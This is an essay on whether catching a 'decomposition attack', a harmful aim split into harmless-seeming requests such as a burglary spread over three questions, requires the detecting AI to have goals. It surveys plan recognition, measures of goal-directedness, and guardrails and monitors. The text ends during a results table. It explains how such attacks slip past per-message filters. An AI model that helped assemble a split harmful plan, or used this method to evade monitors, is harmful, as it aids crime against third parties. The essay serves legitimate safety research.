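# Does recognizing a hidden harmful plan require an AI to be a goal-directed agent?

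## What does it mean to recognize a hidden harmful plan?

A hidden plan is a harmful aim that someone pursues through several requests, none of which reveals it on its own. Suppose over one week a user asks an AI assistant when a named neighbor is usually out, then how long house alarms take to sound, and then what antique silver sells for. People often ask each of these questions for ordinary reasons. Together they suggest a burglary, and an assistant that answered all three would have helped someone prepare it.

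To catch the burglar, a system has to work out what the user wants to do and how the requests would help. People do this partly by imagining how they would commit a burglary themselves, so we may suspect that only a system that can plan and pursue goals could do it. That would be a problem for AI safety, because some researchers hope to build safeguards out of systems that have no goals. But a system may be able to predict the plan and refuse to help without having goals of its own.

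Security researchers call this trick a decomposition attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a user with a harmful intent *h* sending a sequence of sub-requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together can accomplish *h*, though none of them can do so individually. In symbols, ⋃*q*ᵢ ⊨ *h*, while *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*. The sign ⊨ means "entails" in logic, but here it means something looser, like "is enough to accomplish". The divided tasks in the benchmark have three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven, so the burglary example is a short one.

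The burglary example also fits the definition only loosely. Pramod and colleagues study assistants that take actions, such as sending a phishing email. In the burglary, the assistant only gives three answers, and the user has to act on them. The example still fits in that no single request contains the harm.

### Four tasks

"Recognizing" a hidden harmful plan covers four tasks: inferring the user's aim, forecasting what will follow, judging whether that is harmful, and responding. A system could be good at some of these tasks and very bad at others.

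Inference here means drawing a conclusion that goes beyond anything the user has said. The study of how to infer people's aims from their behavior is called plan recognition, and it goes back at least to the 1970s. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) distinguishes plan recognition from predicting what someone will do next, because a plan recognizer has to identify the end product the person intends. For example, a system could correctly predict that a user's next question will be about pawnshops without recognizing that the user is planning a burglary.

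Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, treats plan recognition as the inverse of planning. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, while a recognizer starts from the actions and looks for the plan behind them. In his example, which resembles the burglary, someone gets a gun. If hunting and bank robbery are the only plans on the recognizer's list that involve getting a gun, and the list is complete, the person must be doing one or the other. Then the person goes to a bank. Robbery explains both actions, but so does a hunting trip with a stop to cash a check. In Kautz's theory, the recognizer concludes that it is robbery only by assuming that, unless there is reason to believe otherwise, everything the person does belongs to one plan.

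That assumption would cast suspicion on some innocent people. A user might separately be feeding a neighbor's cat, shopping for an alarm and deciding what to do with a grandmother's cutlery. Kautz granted that a probabilistic method has an advantage over his purely logical one here, because it can account for some plans being more likely than others to begin with.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the odds that a given user is a burglar are 1 to 10,000, and each of the three questions is 20 times as likely to come from a burglar as from anyone else. Each question then multiplies the odds by 20, so the probability that the user is a burglar is about 0.2% after one question, 4% after two and 44% after three. No single question would justify suspicion, and even after all three the user is slightly more likely than not to be harmless. (The multiplication assumes that,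 among burglars and among everyone else, asking one question doesn't make the others more likely. This fails if some users were burgled last month and are therefore more likely to ask all three.) *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) makes the same point without numbers: any one action could serve several goals, and a sequence of actions narrows them down.

In one respect, the burglar is a harder case than most of what the field has studied. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) divides recognition problems into three kinds. In keyhole recognition, the observed person is unaware of the observer. In intended recognition, the person is aware and, in Kautz's account, even arranges things to make the intention clear. In obstructed recognition, the person is aware and deliberately gets in the way. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*,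 the vast majority of methods assume the keyhole case. Someone who spreads three questions over a week so that nobody connects them belongs in the obstructed case. Success on keyhole problems is therefore only partial evidence that a method would catch this user.

Forecasting is separate from inferring the user's aim. A system might be sure that the user wants to rob the neighbor and still have to work out how its answers would affect the outcome. Telling the user the price of silver would hardly affect whether the break-in succeeds, but revealing the neighbor's schedule would affect it a great deal. To predict these effects, the system needs a world model, which is an internal representation that predicts how situations develop, including under different actions, such as what happens if the house is empty or if the assistant declines to answer. It also has to judge whether the user will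 carry out the plan, since a crime novelist, for example, may work out a whole burglary without intending to commit it. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, from an intention, which is a commitment to executing the plan.

The next step is to judge whether the plan is harmful. Somebody organizing a surprise party also wants to know when the neighbor is out and how long the alarm takes, and the inference and the forecast can be just as good. The verdict differs because it depends on some standard of what counts as harmful. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance, so any written standard will have gaps.

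A system can recognize a harmful plan and still answer the request. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes this distinction when it audits models in simulated deployments. If a model complied with a harmful request, the auditors want to know whether it failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and complied anyway. The response can also come from a different system than the one that recognizes the harm. Developers often add a monitor, a second system that reads the conversation and flags or blocks content it classifies as harmful.

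The response also raises the question of agency most directly. As a working definition, a goal-directed agent is a system that selects its outputs because of the outcomes they would bring about, though there are more formal tests, and they don't all agree. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chess engine, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They don't consider a classifier trained only to fit its observations goal-directed, because nothing in its training favors one outcome over another. A system that refuses to discuss the neighbor's schedule *because* a burglary would follow looks, at least on the surface, more like the chess engine.

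### Why the question arises

The simplest safeguard for an assistant is a filter that checks each message separately as it comes in. If a plan is divided into requests *q*ᵢ that are each harmless alone, such a filter can't detect it, however sophisticated the filter is. It could block every question about alarms, but most of the people it blocked would only want to buy one. The safeguard therefore has to consider the requests together and work out what they would make possible, which takes some foresight.

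Systems that can only answer or decline are attractive partly because they seem to lack agency. Older proposals for "tool AI", which would display options and leave the acting to people, have a similar appeal. Safety researchers worry that an AI with goals will seek power, since power is useful for nearly any goal, but a system with no stake in outcomes has no obvious reason to do so. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, by the research group Forethought, considers "refusals-only helpful AI", which declines harmful requests but has no drive to improve the world. Forethought says that without goals the usual argument for power-seeking has less force. However, it is not convinced that developers should start with refusals-only systems. The category is also broader than systems that merely answer or decline, because it could include an AI that carries out long tasks on instruction.

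The two demands are in tension, and one proposed design has to meet both. Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched to research safer AI. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world without preferring any outcome in it. They also expect people to try to misuse it, so one of their safeguards is to have another instance of the same system screen queries by estimating how likely an answer is to cause harm. To stop the burglar, that instance would have to read the question about silver in light of the other two questions and predict a crime, and it is supposed to do this without preferring that the crime be prevented.

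In LawZero's formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that their training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals of its own. They exclude deliberate misuse and adversarial queries. The burglar's week of questions is both, so the argument does not settle whether the predictor can recognize the burglar's plan.

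### What "requires" could mean

Whether recognition "requires" an agent depends on how strong a word that is, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

On the strongest reading, being an agent is part of the concept of recognizing a hidden plan, just as having three sides is part of the concept of a triangle. A single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute this. A printed table could list every possible week of questions with the right verdict beside each. The table has no goals, yet anyone who looked up the burglar's week would find the right answer. One can object that looking up a verdict isn't really recognizing, or that whoever compiled the table must have been an agent. Those objections are fair, but they concern how a recognizer works or where it came from rather than what it does.

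Nobody could build the table, which leads to the engineering reading. Perhaps a recognizer without goals is possible in principle, but no practical method produces one that works well enough. Bengio and colleagues discuss a general version of this worry in an appendix. The objection is that competitive AI systems have to run experiments, gather information, ask targeted questions and adapt as they go, so a passive system would lose out. In the burglary example, an assistant that can ask "why do you want to know?" might well do better than one that can only read the three questions. They reply that people or a scaffold can do this active work, so the predictor at the center can stay free of goals. A scaffold is explicit code around the model that controls when to query it, which tools to call and what to release. This is a reasonable defense of the predictor, but it leaves open whether the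 predictor and scaffold together, which is what the user always deals with, are an agent.

The remaining reading is about tendency. Even if a recognizer without goals is possible and inexpensive, the training that yields good recognizers might also yield agents. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues briefly that it would. It claims that to predict complicated humans, an AI would probably need internal parts that steer its attention toward whatever matters in the problem. It adds that the best way to predict the world successfully is often to push it toward the prediction. The first claim seems plausible, but directing attention inside a problem is very different from directing events outside it, and the page does little to connect the two. Only evidence about training can show whether the connection holds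 in practice.

These readings are easy to confuse. If every assistant on the market had acquired goals in training, that would support the tendency claim but would not affect the conceptual one. Likewise, a proof that a recognizer without goals is conceivable would do little to reassure a company whose training runs kept producing agents.

### The short case for each side

The argument for "yes" is that a system that can predict whether a plan will succeed also has the abilities needed to pursue one. To understand why the neighbor's schedule matters, the system has to represent the break-in, the alarm and the sale, and know which facts make each go well. A simple loop could then use the same ability to forecast the result of each of the system's own options and pick the one that scores best against some goal. With that loop added, the system would be an agent by the working definition.

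One speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the problem lies in how hard it is to search for a powerful plan, and that people are wrong to locate it in the AI that decides and acts. If he is right, taking away an AI's ability to act removes less of the danger than you might expect. It is less clear that this applies to the burglary, because the burglar has already done the searching and the recognizer only has to retrace it.

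The best short statement of the "no" answer is Bengio's comparison in *Introducing LawZero* that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction more formally, separating predictions of what agents will do and what their actions will cause from predictions made in order to influence what happens. An honest predictor that put the chance of a burglary at 44% would give the same figure whether publishing it protected the neighbor or tipped off the thief.

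The comparison with a psychologist shows that one can model a goal without adopting *that* goal. It doesn't show that something with no goals at all could do the modeling, because psychologists have goals of their own, such as understanding their patients and publishing papers, and some of those goals are presumably why they are good at the job. To show that a system without goals could do it, Bengio has to rely on the technical argument about training. That argument does not rule out someone using the predictor as part of an agent, as he and his colleagues acknowledge. So the person arguing for "yes" can be right that the loop is easy to add, and the dispute is then over whether a recognizer needs the loop to do its job, or tends to develop one in training.

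## What makes a system a goal-directed agent?

To find out whether a recognizer needs goals, we need a way to tell whether a system has them, and observing its behavior may not be enough. For example, two hypothetical systems each read a user's requests and either answer or refuse. They respond identically to the same 1,000 requests, including the burglar's.

Engineers fitted one system to labeled examples. People marked a pile of old requests "answer" or "refuse", and training adjusted the system until its outputs matched the marks. The other system learned from consequences. It answered or refused real users, someone measured the harm that followed, and training reinforced whatever it had done when less harm followed. Call them the fitted refuser and the rewarded refuser. (Turning away a harmless user has to count as a small harm here, or the rewarded refuser could do perfectly well by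 refusing everyone.)

By the working definition, an agent selects its outputs because of their outcomes, so the rewarded refuser looks like the better candidate. But researchers disagree about what "because" means here, and some of their tests give the same result for both systems.

### Goals as explanations and goals as causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives, which are to predict a system from its physical properties or from how somebody designed it to work. Most thermostat owners can predict what the device will do from its design. A chess program is harder to predict that way, and it is easier to assume that it wants to win.

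On Dennett's view, the two refusers have an equal claim to a goal, because "It is trying to prevent burglaries" predicts the 1,000 answers of each equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the view also allows several goals to be equally correct, as long as each predicts well. Both refusers could be trying to prevent harm, prevent crime, or protect their owner from bad publicity, and all three goals might predict the 1,000 answers equally well.

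Rajcic and Søgaard contrast this with accounts on which a reason is an internal state that causes the action. On those accounts, what is inside the system matters, and we have to be able to tell a desire from a belief. Philosophers usually do this by "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, like a thermometer's reading, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them, like a thermostat's setting. If a thermometer reads 18 degrees in a 20-degree room, the reading is wrong and ought to change. If a thermostat is set to 20 in an 18-degree room, the setting isn't wrong, and the heater comes on to warm the room.

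The fitted refuser looks more like the thermometer, since training changed its outputs whenever they disagreed with the marks. When harm followed one of the rewarded refuser's answers, training changed the answer to reduce harm next time. But the contrast is blurry, because the mark "refuse" is an instruction rather than a description, so the fitted refuser has learned something belief-like about what other people want done. The rewarded refuser also needs belief-like states, because it can't avoid harm without some way of telling which requests lead to it.

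All of this describes how training treated the systems, which is a separate question from whether either of them now contains a state that works like a thermostat setting. Looking inside them might answer that second question. Rajcic and Søgaard tried something similar with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment seems too limited to support that conclusion, because sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and a probe that reads a network's activity while it works might succeed where a probe of its weights fails.

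### Scoring behavior

*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, turns Dennett's idea into a measurement. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the method uses a system's behavior to calculate how probable it is that the system is an agent optimizing some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) rather than "just a device". Simple utility functions start out with more weight, so it is hard to make a device count as an agent by inventing a contrived goal for it.

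In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the method as a kind of compression, in which a system is an agent if citing a goal gives a shorter description of its behavior. They object that a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress, though this matters less for 1,000 answers. They also object that the method uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the method could wrongly classify it as an agent. Because it uses only actual behavior, the method must also assign our two refusers the same probability.

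MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a probability. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and in slightly simplified notation it is:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behavior, *d* is a decision, *s* is the information available to the system when it makes the decision, and *n* is the number of options. To use the formula, one picks a goal and measures how well it predicts the system's behavior. The prediction, π\*, comes from a set with one entry for each possible level of success at the goal, from terrible to perfect. Each entry reaches its level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, so a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. "Max" selects the entry that predicts the system best, and E averages over the situations the system encounters. The last term subtracts the score from random guessing.

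Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

If both refusers always gave the less harmful of their two possible responses, each would score about 693 over 1,000 decisions, which is the maximum. A system that always gave the *more* harmful response would get the same score, because the formula measures how unlikely the results are to be accidental, and consistently choosing the more harmful response is just as unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for such cases, but leave it out for simplicity.

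The score is best read as evidence about a goal, as the researchers say. In their experiments on a small simulated grid, a policy's score fell as they made the policy more random. The score for reaching the target also fell when they made the target larger, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence that the policy aimed at it. A low score may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong outcome.

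### Changing what a refusal does

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that can distinguish systems with identical records. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is also a mouse, which stands on ice in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, so it should go right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, a mouse that learned this would set off to the left to end up on the right. The rock in the pipe fails this test because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

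Suppose that refusing no longer prevents harm, perhaps because a free search engine gives the same answers just as quickly. The engineers then retrain both systems. The fitted refuser gets the same requests with the same marks, so it still learns to refuse the burglar. For the rewarded refuser, refusing the burglar no longer reduces the harm, and refusing anyone is still a small nuisance, so its best policy is to answer everybody. If the training works, it will learn to do so. (If the nuisance didn't count, answering and refusing would tie, and it could learn to do either.) Only the rewarded refuser adapts, so only it was refusing because of the effects its refusals had.

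The test depends on the retraining, because neither system changes if the engineers leave both alone. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. They count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which can no longer adapt. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, an existing thermostat works as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

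This result is odd if we want to know about the system itself. Both training processes could produce exactly the same network, and it would be strange to say that one copy has a goal and the other doesn't. But identical networks are unlikely in practice, and how a system was trained is good evidence about what it will do on requests unlike the first 1,000.

The problem with the thermostat also arises for the fitted refuser. The people who marked the requests might hear about the search engine and decide to mark everything "answer". Retraining on the new marks would then change the fitted refuser. So the fitted refuser and its labelers can pass the test together, even though the fitted refuser fails when the marks stay fixed. If the marks had recorded a fact, such as whether the user was planning a burglary, the labelers would have had no reason to change them.

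Even a system trained only for accuracy can count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each would earn. The critic's training score depends only on how accurate its predictions are. Their method still classifies the critic as an agent that optimizes accuracy, because it would predict differently if actions had different results. By the same reasoning, the fitted refuser is an agent if we include its training score among the outcomes, but its goal is to match the marks rather than to reduce harm. It can't affect those marks, because they were given before it acts. If engineers retrained it every month on what happened after its own decisions, those decisions could affect its later training. Consequence-invariant training is meant to exclude this kind of feedback.

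### Does it depend on how you look?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables one includes. Abel and colleagues argue that all judgments about agency depend on such choices. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions has no definite answer until someone makes a choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if "set it to 20 degrees" counts as one.

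Both refusers adapt by one standard, because they respond differently to different requests, but not by another, because each follows a fixed rule from request to response. The rewarded refuser passes Kenton's test only if we include its training within the system's boundary.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They are probably right that agency depends on a frame of reference, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a pedestrian crossing a road has good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. If we are worried about AI systems that steer the world, we have reason to include real-world harm among the variables and to draw the boundary around everything that will keep adapting after release. Once we have made those choices, whether the rewarded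 refuser would change is a matter of fact.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure at all, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Their argument is most convincing about *which* goal a system has. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Retraining can answer some of these questions. For example, if refusals stopped preventing burglaries but still prevented fraud, we could retrain the rewarded refuser and see whether it started answering burglars while still refusing fraudsters. But there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested.

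### Three pillars and a double weight

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to pose a danger of humans losing control, so removing any one would remove most of the risk. Our refusers have the same affordances, since each can only answer or refuse, and as far as anyone can tell they are about equally intelligent, so if they differ in agency, they differ in goal-directedness.

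According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier trained on log likelihood has no goal, but one that gives double weight to one class does have a preference. Log likelihood scores a classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the requests that look like the burglar's are harmful, and the classifier reports a probability *p*. Its average score is

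*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = *q*. The classifier does best by reporting the true frequency. If the harmful class counts double, the score becomes

2*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = 2*q*/(1 + *q*). This doubles the odds of harm. The burglar's three questions made the probability of a burglary 44%, and the double-weighted classifier would report just over 60%.

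The claim is right about the plain classifier, and the double-weighted classifier does exaggerate in a direction that somebody chose. It is less clear that this exaggeration amounts to a preference about outcomes. Engineers could get the same classifier by duplicating every harmful example and training on plain log likelihood, which favors neither class. Its reports would be accurate in a world where the odds of meeting a burglar were twice as high. The double-weighted classifier also fails Kenton's test, because the same examples and weights produce the same classifier whether or not refusing prevents anything. It seems more accurate to say that the classifier has a distorted belief and that whoever distorted it has the preference.

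### Whose preference is a threshold?

In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, a guardrail withholds an answer when the estimated probability of harm, *p*, exceeds a threshold, which people set according to "our risk tolerances". The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the probability alone doesn't determine whether to refuse. Let *H* be how bad it is to help a burglar and *C* how bad it is to refuse a harmless user. Refusing is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If helping a burglar is twice as bad as refusing a harmless user, the threshold is one third, so the guardrail would refuse the burglar at 44%, but it would answer him if the threshold were one half.

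The double-weighted classifier with a threshold of one half refuses the same requests as the plain classifier with a threshold of one third, because 2*q*/(1 + *q*) exceeds one half exactly when *q*, the plain classifier's score, exceeds one third. Engineers can therefore move a preference from training to the threshold without changing any answers.

A threshold expresses a preference because it compares how bad two outcomes are, and no amount of data about burglaries could show that comparison to be false. To decide whose preference it is, we can ask who would change the threshold if refusals stopped preventing harm. The predictor wouldn't, and the threshold is only a number in the scaffold. The operator presumably would, so the preference is the operator's, and the operator and guardrail together are an agent in the same way as the thermostat and its designers. If a program adjusted the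 threshold according to how much harm had followed, the system would be a rewarded refuser with one adjustable number, and it would be more natural to attribute the preference to the machine.

Language models are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but that developers typically make it goal-directed through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the latter, the reward reflects whether human raters like the response. If refusing stopped preventing harm, retraining would change the model only if the raters noticed and began to prefer different responses. By Kenton's test, the model is therefore more an agent that pursues approval than one that prevents harm. A model rewarded for completing tasks is closer to the rewarded refuser.

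A language model might also adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because people usually adjust when told that their actions now have different consequences. A language model can be told the same thing. If it then answers a question it would otherwise have refused, it has passed the test of adapting to new consequences, which both finished refusers fail.

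The table gives the verdicts, with "less harm" as the goal unless it names another.

| Test | Fitted refuser | Rewarded refuser | Language model tuned by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Agent if the goal helps predict it | Same verdict as the fitted refuser | Agent if the goal helps predict it |
| Direction of fit | Mostly belief-like | Belief-like and desire-like | Probably both |
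| Orseau and colleagues' agent or device | Same probability as the rewarded refuser | Same probability as the fitted refuser | Depends on the behavior observed |
| MEG, MacDermott and colleagues | Same score as the rewarded refuser | Same score as the fitted refuser | Depends on the outcome measured; a score for its own text means little |
| Adaptation with retraining, Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent if the marks stay fixed | Agent, together with its training | Agent, together with its training, for whatever the reward measures |
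| Adaptation without retraining, Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Possibly an agent, if it adapts to what it reads |
| Reference frames, Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Three pillars, Bengio and colleagues | No goal if its training used plain log likelihood | Has a goal but few affordances | Has goals, and more affordances if it can use tools |

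## Must a system be able to plan in order to infer someone else's aim?

A system can plan, or search for actions that would reach a goal, without having a goal of its own. A car's navigation system, for example, finds a route to wherever the driver wants to go. But planning is a large part of what an agent needs, so if inferring a user's aim required planning, any system that did it well would be close to being an agent.

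The arithmetic of inference involves no planning, and a pocket calculator could do it. The earlier burglary calculation treated all three questions as equally suspicious, but they probably differ. Suppose a burglar is 20 times as likely as anyone else to ask when the neighbor is out, 30 times as likely to ask how long alarms take to sound, and 10 times as likely to ask what antique silver sells for. If 1 user in 10,000 is a burglar, the probability that this user is a burglar rises to 0.2% after the first question, 5.7% after the second and 37.5% after the third.

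As before, multiplying the ratios assumes that the questions are independent, which is wrong for people who were burgled last month. Suppose there are ten of these victims for every burglar, and they are as likely as a burglar to ask each question. They are so rare among innocent users that each individual ratio stays the same. But most of the innocent users who ask all three questions will be victims, so the probability that a user who asks all three is a burglar is only about 8%. More questions of this kind could never raise it above 1 in 11, because victims are as likely as burglars to ask them.

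So the hard part is knowing the ratios and when it is safe to multiply them. One could count what past burglars asked, but chat logs rarely show which users were burglars, and there are no counts for a new combination of questions. Much of the research on plan recognition therefore tries to derive the ratios, or a substitute for them, from knowledge of how plans work.

### Looking the plan up

An early method uses a library of plans. Kautz's thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*, arranges types of events in a hierarchy that records which events are special cases of others and which are steps in others. Kautz also published a version with James Allen in 1986, which Barzilay (2004), in the lecture *Dialogue Systems*, describes as covering a graph. Complete activities are at the top of the graph, and the actions that make them up are below. The recognizer searches for the smallest set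 of complete activities that explains all the observations.

For the burglary, a tiny library might have three entries. "Burglary" includes all three questions, "house-sitting" includes the ones about the neighbor's schedule and the alarm, and "selling an heirloom" includes the one about silver. After two questions, burglary and house-sitting explain the evidence equally well. After the third, burglary explains all the questions by itself, while the innocent explanation needs two entries, so the recognizer selects burglary. This preference for fewer activities counts against an innocent user who is both house-sitting and selling an heirloom.

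This method produces no ratios. Other researchers added probabilities to it, but Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that those versions either assume the probability of each action given each goal is known or estimate it from many observed actions.

A recognizer that uses a library of plans doesn't plan, because it only compares observations with the plans listed there. But the person who wrote the entry for "burglary" had to know how burglaries work, and so did the planning in advance.

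### Running a planner in reverse

Writing down every plan is laborious. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaces the plan library with a description of the possible actions (what each requires, what it changes and how much effort it takes), the starting situation, and a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each. For each goal, the method runs an ordinary planning program twice. One run finds the plan that takes the least effort while including the observed actions in order, and the other finds the plan that takes the least effort without doing so. If the goal is burglary and the observation is the question about the neighbor's schedule, the second plan might have the burglar watch the house for a week instead.

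Let Δ be the cost of the plan with the observed actions minus the cost of the plan without them. It is negative when those actions make the goal cheaper to reach. Ramírez and Geffner assume that, for someone pursuing goal *G*, the odds of doing the observed actions *O* rather than not doing them are exp(−βΔ). The number β sets how strongly people favor cheaper plans. Since the two probabilities must add up to one,

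P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Suppose β is 1 and asking about the schedule saves a burglar three units of effort, so Δ is −3. Someone who only wants to sell silver has no use for the answer, so suppose asking takes this person three extra units of effort and Δ is +3. The formula then gives a probability of asking of about 95% for the burglar and 5% for the seller, a ratio of about 20. This is the ratio we made up earlier, now derived from what a burglar needs to know.

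The second of those costs is unrealistic for a chatbot. A pointless question takes a few seconds to type, so Δ for the silver seller is close to 0, and the formula implies that half of all people selling silver ask when a neighbor is out. The ratio then drops from 20 to about 2. This happens because the method compares only the best plan of each kind and doesn't add up the alternatives, a simplification that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. They give the example of four plans of equal cost, only one of which contains the observed action. The formula gives the action a probability of one half, when it should be one quarter. A chatbot user has thousands of equally easy questions to choose from, so the error would be much larger.

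The method did well in tests. In one set of problems, a simulated hacker attacks up to three servers, aiming to gain access, vandalize them, steal information or do some combination of these. With only a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, the method always ranked the true goal as most likely, though an average of 1.8 of the 15 candidates tied for first. With half the actions visible, the true goal always ranked first alone. These results are averages over just 15 problems, and the simulated hacker always followed an optimal plan and never tried to mislead anyone.

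The method can work even when the actor isn't perfectly efficient. Ramírez and Geffner's previous version kept only goals for which an optimal plan fitted the observations. In their example, someone wanders across a grid toward one of six places without taking a shortest path to any of them. The older version would reject all six goals, while the newer one gradually shifts probability to the right place, which is clearly the most likely by the eleventh step.

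### Learning from behavior

Both methods above choose from a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function, a numerical score for how much the actor values each outcome. The usual procedure is to guess a reward function, calculate how someone with those values would behave, compare this with what the actor did, and adjust the guess. Calculating that behavior is planning, so this method also uses a planner to work backward from behavior to values.

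Behavior alone doesn't determine a person's aim. Someone who values every outcome equally could reasonably do anything, so "this user doesn't care what happens" fits any behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the classical method of inferring goals from behavior also assumes that people behave optimally, though later versions allow for random mistakes. It cites a 2025 proof that differences between an actor's beliefs about the world and reality strictly limit what anyone can infer about the actor's goals. For example, a burglar who wrongly thinks a house has no alarm won't ask about alarms, and a recognizer that doesn't account for his mistake will treat this as a sign of innocence.

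In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained ToMnet, a neural network with no planner, to observe artificial actors in small grid mazes and predict what they would do next. One part of the network summarizes how an actor behaved in earlier mazes, another summarizes what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. Nothing in the design specifies that actors have goals or prefer short routes.

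In one experiment, each actor had its own preferences among four objects and calculated the best route. From an actor's behavior in one maze, ToMnet could predict where the actor would go in another. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train 120 actors that were more complicated, including some that were blind and some that had no memory. When tested on 120 new actors, ToMnet could identify which kind an actor was from its past behavior.

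"Machine Theory of Mind" also tested whether ToMnet could predict an actor with a false belief. Sometimes the objects in the maze changed places where the actor couldn't see them. ToMnet had information about the whole maze, but it correctly predicted that the actor would mostly carry on as if nothing had moved. It did this even when the training data contained no such swaps. However, it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the actors, so it didn't perfectly separate the actor's information from its own.

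Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that an observer like this doesn't have to be able to carry out the behavior it predicts. This is good evidence that a recognizer doesn't need a *built-in* planner, but weaker evidence that no planning takes place. To predict where a route-planning actor will go in an unfamiliar maze, the network has to reach roughly the same answer as the actor's planner. It might use rough rules such as "head for the favorite object and go around walls", or it may have learned something like a search for routes. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, and in a small maze rough rules would often predict the route well.

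### Language models

A language model might infer aims from its general knowledge of people, without a list of plans or a separate planner. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models, without worked examples, standard puzzles about stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and running a dock with robots. Each puzzle listed the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of what the actor had done.

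For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program that relies on landmarks. A landmark is an action that every plan for a goal must include, such as getting into the house in a burglary. The program works out the landmarks for each goal beforehand, then only has to calculate what fraction of them the actor has completed. Finding all the landmarks can be as hard as planning, but a fast approximation is enough.

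The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the true goal was among the recognizer's top choices.

| Recognizer | 10% of actions seen | 50% of actions seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
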